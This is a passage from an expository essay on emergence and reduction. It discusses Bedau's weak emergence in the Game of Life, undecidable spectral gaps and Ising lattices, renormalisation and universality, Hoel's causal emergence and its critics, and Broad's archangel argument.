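Bedau admits he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can be derived only by simulation. The evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut, which is weaker than a proof because people sometimes find them. For example, Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, stores the results for blocks of cells it has already computed and reuses them. This lets it skip enormous numbers of steps in very regular patterns, but it helps much less with disorderly ones. Bedau also grants that no sharp line separates a shortcut from a simulation, and that weak emergence comes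 in degrees.

Bedau defines weak emergence by which derivations exist, not by which ones people have found. This is his reply to the objection that weak emergence concerns us and not the system, since a property that merely takes a long calculation to derive would stop being emergent for anyone with enough patience or a fast enough computer. A being like Laplace's calculator would finish sooner than we do, but it would have to go through the same steps. If someone discovered a shortcut for the R pentomino, we would learn that its fate had never been weakly emergent.

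Bedau concedes part of the objection. If a disorderly crowd of cells happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders in a row, the only explanation is the history of each cell involved, and he agrees that any independence this stream has from the cells merely reflects the limits of our knowledge. An identical stream from a glider gun has a further explanation. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have fired six more, and many other arrangements of cells would have produced the same stream. A list of what each cell did leaves out these facts. In a later paper, *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), Bedau argues that weak emergence is a complex pattern in the causal structure of nature, whether or not anyone notices it.

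This seems a good answer to the charge that weak emergence depends on the observer, because the length of the shortest derivation is a mathematical fact. But the answer also assumes that a derivation exists. Laplace's calculator could work out what happens to the R pentomino from the rules and the starting pattern, without observing anything or learning a further law. Irreducibility alone therefore does not support strong emergence, however long the calculation takes.

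### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Some questions about Life can't be answered by any general method, because gliders can carry signals. In a regular stream, a glider can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles can destroy each other if the timing is right. If a gun fires a steady stream across an incoming signal, each glider in the signal removes one of the gun's gliders, and each gap lets one through. The gun's stream then carries the opposite of the signal, so the arrangement is a NOT gate. Other arrangements of guns and eaters (patterns that absorb gliders) act as AND and OR gates.

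Conway proved that such gates can form a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with an endless tape of symbols and a head that moves along it (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018, *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*). The head is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies what the head writes, which state it enters and whether it moves left or right. The machine halts if it enters a special final state. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a machine with a single fixed table can carry out any computation specified on its tape. A Life pattern that works like this universal machine can therefore run any algorithm.

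Turing also proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose that a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it doesn't halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

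The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Because Life patterns can imitate any Turing machine, no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. If a pattern does settle, running it for long enough will show this. But a pattern that has not settled after a billion steps may do so on the next step or never.

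Any single step of Life can be calculated, however far ahead it is. The undecidable questions are about all the steps at once, such as whether a pattern ever settles. For these questions, "derivable in principle" is ambiguous, because it depends on whether Laplace's calculator can complete infinitely many steps. If it must finish after a finite number, however large, it has no method that answers every such question. If it can complete infinitely many, it can run the pattern's whole future and determine whether it settles. Bedau treats macrostates that require an infinite simulation as a more stringent kind of weak emergence.

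### A magnet that computes

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, carry this undecidability over to a model of matter, the Ising lattice, which physicists first used to describe magnets. It is a grid of spins, each of which represents a tiny magnet and has the value 0 or 1. Only adjacent spins interact, and an arrangement of spins has the energy

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

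Here s_x is the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M_x is the external magnetic field at x. The ground state is the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy.

With suitable strengths, the ground state performs logic. Take three spins a, b and c with the energy

ab − 2ac − 2bc + 3c

If a and b are both 1, the energy is 0 when c = 1 and 1 when c = 0. If either is 0, the energy is 0 when c = 0 and at least 1 when c = 1. So in the lowest-energy arrangement, c is 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, as in an AND gate. A fourth spin that copies a lets the gate fit on one square of the grid, so that only neighbours interact.

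Gu and colleagues show that blocks of spins can perform any logical operation in this way, and join the blocks into a repeating lattice. A magnetic field along one edge fixes a row of spins, which encodes the starting pattern of a cellular automaton (a system of cells that update by a local rule, like Life). Each further row of blocks encodes the next step. A flat lattice can record the whole history of an automaton whose cells form a line, and some automata of this kind, such as Rule 110, can run any computation.

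Gu and colleagues add large blocks of spins to connect the computation with something a physicist might measure. The spins in each block are mostly 0 or mostly 1, depending on whether one cell of the automaton is dead or alive. These blocks outweigh everything else in the lattice, so the lattice's magnetisation, the proportion of spins with the value 1, depends on how many of the automaton's cells are alive, averaged over its entire history. That average can depend on the result of the computation, so no algorithm can find the magnetisation of every such lattice. They prove the same for how closely spins a fixed distance apart agree. The proofs cover only the ground state, although the team expects similar results at higher temperatures.

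### The spectral gap

Modern theories of materials use quantum mechanics, where one of the first questions about a system is whether it has a spectral gap. A quantum system of limited size can have only certain energies. If λ₀ is the lowest and λ₁ the next, the spectral gap is

Δ = λ₁ − λ₀

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, study L × L grids of quantum particles in which the interactions between neighbours are the same everywhere. They call a system gapped if it has a single ground state and the energy gap above it, Δ, stays larger than some fixed positive number for every sufficiently large L. They call it gapless if the energies above the ground state merge into a continuous range as L grows. Distant particles are almost uncorrelated in a gapped system but can be correlated in a gapless one, as at some phase transitions.

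For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues construct a grid that is gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on the input n and gapless if the machine runs forever. When the grid is gapped, Δ is at least 1 in units where no interaction is stronger than 1. An algorithm that could classify every grid as gapped or gapless would therefore solve the halting problem.

One of the numbers that set the interactions encodes the digits of n. Following an idea of the physicist Richard Feynman, Cubitt and colleagues choose the interactions so that the ground state is a quantum combination of all the stages of a computation, which begins by reading these digits. They also add an energy penalty for halting. The penalty from one long computation would be too small to matter in a large grid, so they impose a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, each with its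 own copy of the computation. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows. This raises a continuous range of energies above a single isolated state, leaving a gap between them. If the machine never halts, the continuous range stays at the bottom.

In the halting case, the grid looks gapless as L increases until the squares are large enough for the machine to finish, and then a gap of size 1 suddenly appears. No algorithm can calculate in general how large the grid must be for this to happen. Physicists often calculate the gap for a series of small systems and extrapolate to a large one, but with these grids that method can fail without warning. Bausch and colleagues extended the theorem to chains of particles, some of which have a gap at every length up to an uncomputably large one and then lose it.

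The edges of a finite system complicate these results, because particles at the ends of a chain can close a gap that exists everywhere else. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, June 2026) instead studies an infinite system without edges. Its subject is the bulk gap, the least energy needed to disturb the system's ground state locally. If there are several ground states, the bulk gap is the largest gap that any of them has.

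To test a proposed gap γ, their algorithm takes a finite window of the infinite system and checks whether any set of average measurement results in that window is consistent with a ground state in which every local disturbance raises the energy by at least γ. If there is none, the bulk gap must be smaller than γ. Wider windows and more detailed tests rule out more values, and Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting upper bounds converge to the true gap. They applied the algorithm to a much-studied model of a magnet in which the spins form a kagome pattern, a lattice of triangles that meet at their corners, and found that the bulk gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours. Physicists still don't know whether this model has a gap.

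No algorithm can provide matching bounds from below. Xu and colleagues construct chains whose bulk gap is zero if a given Turing machine halts and at least 4 if it runs forever. If the machine halts, the upper bound eventually drops below 4, which proves that it halts. If lower bounds also converged to the true gap, they would eventually rise above zero for a machine that never halts, which would prove that it never halts. Running both methods side by side would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For the same reason, no general formula can specify how long to run the upper-bound algorithm to get within a given distance of the true gap. However long it has run, an upper bound of 4 doesn't show whether the true gap is 4 or zero, because the next step could still lower the bound.

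### Was Anderson right that more is different?

Gu and colleagues set out to strengthen *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied the "constructionist" idea that one could start from these laws and reconstruct the universe. His main examples involve broken symmetry, in which a large system settles into a state less symmetrical than its laws. The atoms of a crystal, for example, take up particular places even though the laws are the same everywhere. Mainwood (2006), in *Is More Different?*, describes a movement of "New Emergentists" who take discoveries in the physics of solids and liquids as support for a version of the old philosophical doctrine of emergence.

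Gu and colleagues conclude that no one can deduce the laws governing quantities such as the magnetisation of an infinite lattice from first principles, so even a "theory of everything" might not explain all natural phenomena. The title of a blog post about their paper, Backreaction's *Infinity Really is Different* (2008), points to the difficulty that real magnets are finite. A lattice of 20 by 20 spins has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, and Laplace's calculator could find the ground state by checking them all. Gu and colleagues grant that finite systems are computable, but answer that we would not understand real materials without concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems.

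Physicists rely on infinite limits, including one in the derivation of the fluid equations. Such a limit is informative about a real gas only because large finite gases already behave almost as the limit predicts. Finite versions of the undecidable grids, however, need not behave like the infinite grid at any size that anyone could build. A laboratory sample might look gapless while the infinite grid has a gap, and then the undecidable fact about the infinite grid is irrelevant to the sample.

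*From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) supports Anderson in a different way. Under its definition, emergence occurs when an agent discovers by observation a short, predictive large-scale model that it could not have derived algorithmically from the microscopic rules. The paper argues that even when an agent can simulate every step of a finite system, the hard part is finding the short model, which is a problem of compression. This is closer to what physicists faced with superconductivity, where experiments guided them to the theory.

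The theorems also concern whole families of systems. For any single grid, some algorithm trivially gives the right answer, because one program prints "gapped", another prints "gapless", and one of them must be correct. Cubitt and colleagues proved a second result that applies to single systems, but it concerns proofs instead of algorithms. For any consistent set of axioms that can express arithmetic and that a computer can list, the family contains a grid that cannot be proved either gapped or gapless from those axioms.

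They could not say which grid this was until *A Note on the Second Spectral Gap Incompleteness Theorem* (Cubitt, 2021) showed how to construct one. For ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, the construction uses a Turing machine with 7,910 internal states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts only if it finds one. The grid is gapped if ZFC contains a contradiction and gapless if it does not. Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that the grid is gapless.

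Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and if it is, the grid is gapless. Gu and colleagues suggest that physicists may have to adopt the values of some large-scale properties as axioms, perhaps on the basis of experiments. For Cubitt's grid, assuming that ZFC is consistent is enough, without any measurement. Stronger axioms will always leave some other grid undecided, but deciding it would require more mathematics rather than a new law about matter.

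Another weakness, which Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that all these systems are artificial. They don't know whether the systems would still be undecidable if the interactions changed slightly. Their particles also need an enormous number of possible states. Nobody has shown that the kagome magnet, or any other material that physicists study, is undecidable.

The theorems support Anderson in a narrow sense. No single procedure can derive the behaviour of the infinite system for every set of microscopic laws, so constructionism fails as a general claim. It may still hold for the crystals and superconductors that Anderson discussed. *More is Different…Sometimes* argues that his published position is consistent with reductionism and provides no evidence that emergent phenomena exist. That seems right if "emergent" means not fully determined by the microscopic facts, because those facts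 fully determine the behaviour of all the undecidable systems.

### Determined but not provable

If two infinite grids have exactly the same interactions, one cannot be gapped and the other gapless, even if no proof from ZFC settles which they are. The interactions determine the gap just as numbers determine their sum, so in the terms introduced earlier, the gap supervenes logically on the interactions. By contrast, a law of the kind Broad imagined could vary while everything microscopic stayed the same.

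Lower-level facts determine a higher-level fact if they could not hold without it. The higher-level fact is provable from them if a finite chain of reasoning leads to it from a description of the lower-level facts and some accepted axioms. Whether Cubitt's grid has a gap is determined by the lower-level facts but not provable from them in ZFC. This distinction is easy to miss because familiar higher-level facts, such as the pressure of a gas, are both determined and provable.

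This is a problem for definitions of strong emergence based on deducibility, such as Chalmers's. If "deducible" means provable in ZFC, the grid's lack of a gap is strongly emergent, even though it requires none of the extra basic laws that strong emergence was supposed to involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar mismatch in Broad, who meant his condition to concern how things are but tested for it using deducibility, which concerns what can be known.

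One remedy is to define strong emergence by supervenience alone, as natural supervenience without logical supervenience. Chalmers describes the standard case this way, and the grid would not qualify. But supervenience by itself gives no test. Philosophers usually test whether a connection is logically necessary by asking whether anyone could deduce one side from the other, which brings the question back to deducibility.

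Others might prefer to define emergence as supervenience without reduction, so that anything fixed by the lower level but not derivable from it would count as emergent. In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) rejects this definition, as well as the common view that emergence and reduction are incompatible. The glider is evidence for his second point, since it is a novel pattern with its own law and follows completely from the rules for cells.

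One can also keep Chalmers's definition but broaden what counts as deduction. An ideal reasoner with no fixed list of axioms and no limit on the number of steps could work out the energies of the grid at every size and see whether the gap persists. What can be deduced also depends on the starting facts. The undecidability theorems concern deduction from the interactions alone, while the microphysical facts also include the state of every particle. Given the value of every spin in the infinite Ising lattice, the magnetisation is just their average, although it is taken over infinitely many spins.

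With these allowances, the undecidable properties of grids and magnets no longer count as strongly emergent, because deducing them requires only more steps or more mathematics. Anyone who claims that consciousness is strongly emergent must therefore argue that an ideal reasoner who knew every microphysical fact still could not deduce it.

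## When more detail improves an explanation and when it does not

A complete derivation can still be a poor explanation. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated this with a board that has a round hole an inch across and a square hole an inch high. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, passes through the square hole but not the round one. From the positions and velocities of all the atoms, Laplace's calculator could work out every possible path of the peg and find that none leads through the round hole. But a child could give a better explanation, which is that the board and peg are rigid and the peg, which measures 1.33 inches diagonally, is too wide for the round hole.

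The atomic calculation covers one peg and one board. It does not separate the facts that stop the peg from the far larger number that make no difference, such as how a particular atom is vibrating. The geometrical explanation works equally well for pegs of steel or ice, and it shows what would have to change for the peg to fit.

Putnam doubted that the atomic deduction was an explanation at all, but that seems too strong. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the atomic account does explain what happened to this peg, and that the choice between a general account and a detailed one depends on what we want to know. The geometric explanation also works only if the peg is rigid. A peg of soft butter would squeeze through, and to explain why a wooden one does not, we need to describe the bonds between its molecules.

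Rigidity and squareness are multiply realisable, which means that systems with different lower-level make-up can have them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gives another example, money, which can take the form of coins, banknotes or entries in a bank's computer. Multiple realisability is compatible with supervenience, because a peg's atoms still fix its shape. But it complicates Nagel's bridge principles, since any physical definition of "money" would be an endless list.

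Jaegwon Kim, a critic of Fodor, compared such properties to jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A law tested only on jadeite might fail for nephrite. If the realisers of a property have nothing relevant in common, we should not expect them to obey the same law, so we need an explanation when they do. The explanation is easy for pegs, but physicists did not have one for boiling liquids and magnets until the 1970s.

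### Which details drop out at a critical point

If we heat water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid expands and the vapour above it grows denser. At 647 kelvin the two densities become equal, and the boundary between liquid and vapour disappears. This is the critical point of water. A magnet has one too, at the temperature where it loses its magnetisation. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference between the two densities, or the strength of the magnetisation, follows

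M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

The exponent β is about 0.326 for water, carbon dioxide and xenon, and also for magnets whose atoms can point in only two opposite directions, so in all of them M falls by about a fifth each time the gap between the temperature and T_c halves. Physicists call this agreement between different materials universality.

The Ising model reproduces the exponent with almost no detail. The standard version, which Okounkov (2022) defines in *The Ising model in our dimension and our times*, differs from the computing magnets of Gu and colleagues in having the same interaction everywhere. Each spin σ is +1 or −1, and the energy and the probability of an arrangement are

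Energy = −Σ σσ′,  Probability = exp(−Energy/T) / Z

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbours, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A pair of neighbours has an energy of −1 if they agree and +1 if they disagree. An isolated pair is therefore e², or 7.4, times as likely to agree as to disagree at T = 1, but only 1.2 times as likely at T = 10. In a large three-dimensional lattice, most spins point the same way at low temperatures, and this order vanishes at a critical temperature with β = 0.326. The model also describes a fluid if +1 stands for a small region that contains a molecule and −1 for an empty one.

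To see why so little detail is enough, physicists use renormalisation, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It consists of coarse-graining a system over and over and following what happens to its interactions. For spins in a single line, one can do this exactly. Let K = 1/T be the strength of the interaction, and remove every second spin by adding up the probabilities of its two values. If the spins on either side of a removed spin agree, the total is proportional to e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they disagree, it is proportional to 2. The remaining spins therefore behave as though they were neighbours with a new strength

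K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

If K starts at 1, repeated steps reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, so spins sixteen places apart hardly affect each other. A larger starting value only delays the decline, so the initial strength makes no difference at large scales. A line of spins therefore has no critical point above absolute zero.

In three dimensions the calculation needs approximations, and each step also creates new interactions between more distant spins. But there is a fixed point, a set of interactions that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Near it, each doubling of scale roughly triples the temperature's distance from its critical value, while the most persistent difference between materials shrinks to about 56 per cent of its previous size. A crystal of 10²² atoms allows about 24 doublings, which would reduce such a difference to a millionth of its original size. Materials with the same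 number of dimensions, the same spin symmetry and short-range interactions therefore have the same exponent, whatever their other differences.

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, concludes that adding features to the Ising model would not make it better at revealing such general behaviour. Extra features would help with other questions, such as the temperature at which a particular substance reaches its critical point. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 304 kelvin, less than half the temperature for water, and nobody can predict either number without knowing how the molecules attract each other.

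The physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines draw a more radical conclusion from universality. Some effects in cold materials are so exact that physicists use them to measure constants of nature. Laughlin and Pines argued that these effects would stay exact even if the microscopic theory were different, and that the theory is therefore irrelevant to them. In *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, Drossel (2019) discusses their article and asks whether a microscopic law can determine what a system does and also be irrelevant to it. Renormalisation shows how it can. The actual law determines the outcome, but many other laws would have led to the same one.

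### Does the explanation need an infinite magnet?

Strictly speaking, no finite magnet has a critical point. A phase transition is a sudden change in the quantities that describe a material. Kadanoff explains why a finite Ising model can't have one. The model's properties all follow from Z, a sum of one exponential for each arrangement of the spins. Each exponential is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them also varies smoothly, as does its logarithm, and only an infinite sum can produce a jump. Physicists still disagreed about this in 1937, when the chairman of a meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals put the question to a vote.

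In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), the philosopher Robert Batterman concluded that the infinite limit is indispensable for explaining universality. Physicists explain universality by the fixed point, which a system can reach only if they can coarse-grain it without end. In a finite magnet, coarse-graining must stop once the blocks are as large as the magnet. On Batterman's view, a theory that described only finite collections of atoms would leave universality unexplained, however detailed it was.

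Butterfield replies in *Less is Different* that the behaviour to be explained already appears in large finite systems, before the limit is reached. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that below the critical temperature all N spins of a magnet turn together, and that each is as strong a magnet as a single electron. As an outside field B passes through zero, the average magnetisation reverses as tanh(NμB/kT), where μ is the strength of one spin. This curve is smooth for every finite N. But with 10²² spins at room temperature, nearly the whole change takes place within 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ tesla, a range more than a hundred trillion times smaller than the Earth's magnetic field, so no laboratory could distinguish it from a jump.

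The same reply works for the fixed point, since 24 doublings are enough to make the differences between materials negligible. Batterman is right that physicists get their sharp definitions from the infinite system and learn from it what to look for. But the atoms of a real magnet produce the behaviour without any infinity, as do those of the thin gases in the fluid derivation.

### How much detail a mechanism needs

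Philosophers of neuroscience have had a similar argument about models of the brain. In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism that produces it. In a separate paper that year, Kaplan added that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains a phenomenon better.

Their view fits the history of the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for it, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. In these equations, the ease with which sodium crosses the cell membrane is proportional to m³h, where m and h are quantities between 0 and 1 that change with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the cube because it fitted their measurements. The equations predicted the shape and speed of the impulse well, but they did not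 explain how a membrane could let sodium through at one moment and block it at the next. Biologists later supplied that detail when they found proteins that form pores in the membrane and open and close with the voltage.

Mazviita Chirimuuta objected in 2014 that other questions need less detail. In many circuits, from the fruit fly's sense of smell to the visual cortex of mammals, each neuron's response is roughly its own input divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Different circuits seem to do this through different cellular mechanisms. A complete account of the fly's cells would explain how the fly does it, but not why so many circuits perform the same calculation. Chirimuuta sought an explanation in what the calculation achieves, such as keeping a neuron's response within its limited range when the input varies widely.

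Craver and Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* that they had never meant that every detail improves an explanation. Only relevant details do, meaning those that make a difference to the phenomenon being explained. This narrows the dispute considerably, but Batterman and Collin Rice still maintain that an explanation of a shared pattern must show why the other details are irrelevant. They seem to be right about the critical point, because renormalisation explains why the chemistry is irrelevant and a list of the relevant features does not. The same problem arises for large brain models, which can match a recording without showing which of their many parameters mattered.

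### Can a coarse description contain more causal information?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further, and argues that a coarse description can capture the causes in a system better than a complete one. Hoel calls this causal emergence, an idea first published with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures it by effective information. An imaginary experimenter sets a system with n possible states to each state equally often and observes which state comes next. If p_ij is the probability that state i leads to state j, and q_j is the average of p_ij over all the starting states, then

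EI = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log₂(p_ij / q_j)

The result is how many bits we learn, on average, about the next state from knowing the chosen one. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on and off scores 1 bit, and a dial that sets a lamp to any of 256 levels of brightness scores 8. If the lamp is off a fifth of the time when the switch is up, the switch scores only 0.61 bits.

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with a probability of 1/7, and the eighth always leads to itself. Every state is then equally common as an outcome, so each q_j is 1/8. Setting the system to one of the first seven states yields log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, because it rules out only the eighth state. Setting it to the eighth yields log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The average is

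EI = ⅞ × 0.19 + ⅛ × 3 ≈ 0.54 bits

If we group the first seven states into one state, A, and call the eighth B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The reliable switch behaves the same way, so the coarse description scores 1 bit.

Hoel compares this with sending messages over a noisy line. If the sender uses all eight states as symbols, the line scrambles seven of them, whereas a sender who uses only A and B has fewer symbols to choose from, but they all arrive correctly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the amount of information a line carries depends on how often the sender uses each symbol, and called the maximum the line's capacity. In Hoel's view, a coarse description is a code that uses more of a system's capacity.

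### The weighting objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, attributes the whole gain to a change of weights. The detailed experiment sets the system to the eighth state one time in eight, while the coarse experiment sets it to that same state, called B, half the time. If the detailed experiment also sets the system to the eighth state half the time and to each of the others one time in fourteen, q_j is 1/14 for the first seven states and 1/2 for the eighth. Setting the system to one of the first seven then yields log₂(14/7), or 1 bit, and setting it to the eighth yields log₂ 2, also 1 bit, so the detailed description scores 1 bit, the same as the coarse one.

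The reverse also holds. If the coarse experiment chooses B only one time in eight, its score falls to 0.54.

| How often the experiment chooses the eighth state | Detailed description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Causal emergence appears only when we compare the detailed score in the top row with the coarse score in the bottom row. Aaronson points out that when the weights match, the exact state always predicts the future at least as well as a summary of that state, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the summary.

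Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that matching the weights is a mistake. If we matched them, we would have to weight a light switch's "up" and "down" positions by the atoms that make up each one to measure how strongly the switch controls a lamp, even though this weighting has nothing to do with how well the switch works. Researchers in a medical trial assign patients to two treatments in equal numbers without considering how many molecular arrangements would count as each treatment. Hoel also objects to giving the detailed experiment the coarse weights, because this treats the detailed description as if it were already coarse.

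The reply is a good defence of using equal weights in experiments with switches and treatments, but it does not show that the detailed description lacks any information. The eight-state system has a capacity of exactly 1 bit. The coarse description reaches that capacity, and Hoel accepts that coarse descriptions can never exceed it.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object to the equal weights, which are added from outside the system, and to the averaging. Setting a system to A can mean setting it to any of seven states, which would be ambiguous if those states had different effects. For example, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type of cholesterol goes up.

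### The 2025 revision

In *Now published*, Hoel acknowledges that effective information left some people unconvinced. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) sets out a new version of the theory that replaces effective information with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that its effect follows. Its necessity is one minus the probability that the same effect would follow from the system's other states. A description's score is the average sufficiency plus the average necessity, minus one.

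With equal weights, the detailed description of the eight states has an average sufficiency of 0.25 and an average necessity of 0.89, for a score of 0.14, while the coarse description scores 1. This time the gain does not depend on mismatched weights. If both experiments choose the eighth state half the time, the detailed description scores 0.54 and the coarse one scores 1. If both choose it one time in eight, the scores are 0.14 and 1.

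But the two descriptions are now scored on different effects. State 3 leads to state 5 only one time in seven, which lowers the detailed score. It always leads to one of the first seven states, and the detailed description contains this fact too. But state 3 is not necessary for that effect, because six other states would have done the same. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the room was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the molecules was not, since countless other arrangements would have produced it. The revised theory therefore puts a number on what Putnam noticed about the peg.

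Leaving out detail usually makes a description worse, but some groupings of states improve it. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) use a closely related score to search all 4,140 ways of grouping eight states for those that improve on every finer grouping. In a system with six states, the full description scores 0.63, an arbitrary grouping into three scores 0.13 and the best grouping into pairs scores 0.84. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) tested over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics and psychology and found examples of causal emergence with all of them, so the gains are not specific to one formula.

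The gains disappear if every detailed state has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor, because each state is then fully sufficient and fully necessary for the next. Newton's laws have this property for a closed system such as the hard spheres in a box. Hoel answers that a closed model without any uncertainty would have to include the whole universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside. This is a fair point about the models scientists use, which always leave something out. But it means that the gains come from what those models omit, so they are not evidence that the complete microphysical facts omit a cause.

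Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, reached a similar conclusion about the original theory. Changing a system's coarse state also changes its detailed state, so the coarse level has no causal powers of its own. It does provide better explanations, and these depend on real patterns.

### Missing detail, missing concepts and structural gaps

A physical model may fail to explain something because it lacks detail. Models of the nerve impulse had this problem before anyone had found the pores in the membrane. Better measurements close this kind of gap, and a larger simulation may help if it includes the parts that matter.

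A model can also contain every relevant detail and still leave us puzzled because, like Chalmers's being with no concept of life, we lack the concepts to see what matters in it. Similarly, the physicist Anthony Leggett, whom Drossel quotes, says that the usual derivations of Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, depend on approximations that hardly anyone would think of without already knowing the answer. Closing a conceptual gap requires finding the right coarse-graining. More data will not close it and may make the pattern harder to see.

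Detail and concepts of this sort all concern structure, which is what parts a system has, how they are related and how they change. Temperature, magnetisation and the calculation that the fly's neurons perform are all structural. A structural gap would exist if some fact about a system could not be deduced from its structure, even by a reasoner who had every detail and every structural concept. Adding detail or new structural concepts to a model would not explain such a fact. No fact about fluids or magnets has turned out to be of this kind. Aaronson defends reductionism about everything except consciousness, which he explicitly leaves out of his argument.

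It can be hard to tell whether an open gap is structural or conceptual. Superconductivity had no satisfactory microscopic theory for 46 years, until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957 by the pairing of electrons. Before then, someone could have mistaken the missing concept for a limit of physics.

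## Strong emergence and the case for new laws

In the early 1920s, physicists could not explain why hydrogen combines with oxygen, or why it does so in fixed proportions. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad took seriously the possibility that no such explanation exists, because some wholes might obey laws that nobody could work out from any amount of knowledge about their parts. His examples included chemical compounds and smells. Physicists explained how chemical compounds form within a few years, but philosophers still debate whether smells can be explained in physical terms.

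### Broad's archangel

Suppose a whole consists of parts A, B and C in a certain arrangement. Broad calls a property of the whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave on their own and in other arrangements. A clock's behaviour is not emergent by this standard, because someone who has studied springs and wheels elsewhere can predict it without having seen a clock.

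Such a prediction needs a rule for combining the effects of the parts, and Broad points out that this rule also comes from experience. Two taps that each deliver ten litres a minute may deliver less than twenty together if they share a pipe. Physicists had to discover by experiment how two forces on the same particle combine, but the rule they found worked for every mechanical system. Chemists had no such rule, so they could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying silver chloride itself, however much they knew about silver, chlorine and their other compounds.

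Broad used the term "trans-ordinal law" for an irreducible law that ties the properties of a whole to its make-up, because such a law connects one order, or level, of nature with the next. He saw nothing unscientific in these laws, which would support predictions and experiments as other laws do. They are unusual only in that nobody could know of them before observing an example of the higher-level thing.

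To separate what cannot be deduced from what is merely hard to deduce, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who could calculate as well as Laplace's calculator and also see individual atoms. If chemistry is purely mechanical, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, a gas with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. But he could not deduce its pungent smell. He could predict the changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves behind it, but he would not know that any smell went with them "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself".

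Broad claimed only that the laws of chemical compounds were irreducible as far as anyone knew, and he allowed that they might seem so because we knew too little about atoms or because our mathematics was too weak. For smells and colours, he thought such an explanation was logically impossible. He argued that we can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but that nobody could form the idea of sky-blue without having seen it.

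That reason is not enough by itself, because a fair test has to give the archangel the relevant concepts. He could get them by smelling ammonia once. Broad's position implies that he would still need a further law to work out, from the atoms in a rat, that ammonia smells the same way to the rat.

### How quantum mechanics undercut half of the claim

In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained the bond between two hydrogen atoms using the equation that Erwin Schrödinger had published the year before. They put in only the electrical attractions and repulsions among two nuclei and two electrons. Because electrons are indistinguishable, the state of the pair has to combine the arrangement with electron 1 at the left nucleus and electron 2 at the right with the arrangement in which they have swapped places. One can add these two arrangements or subtract them, which gives two possible energies:

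E± = 2E₀ + (Q ± A) / (1 ± S²)

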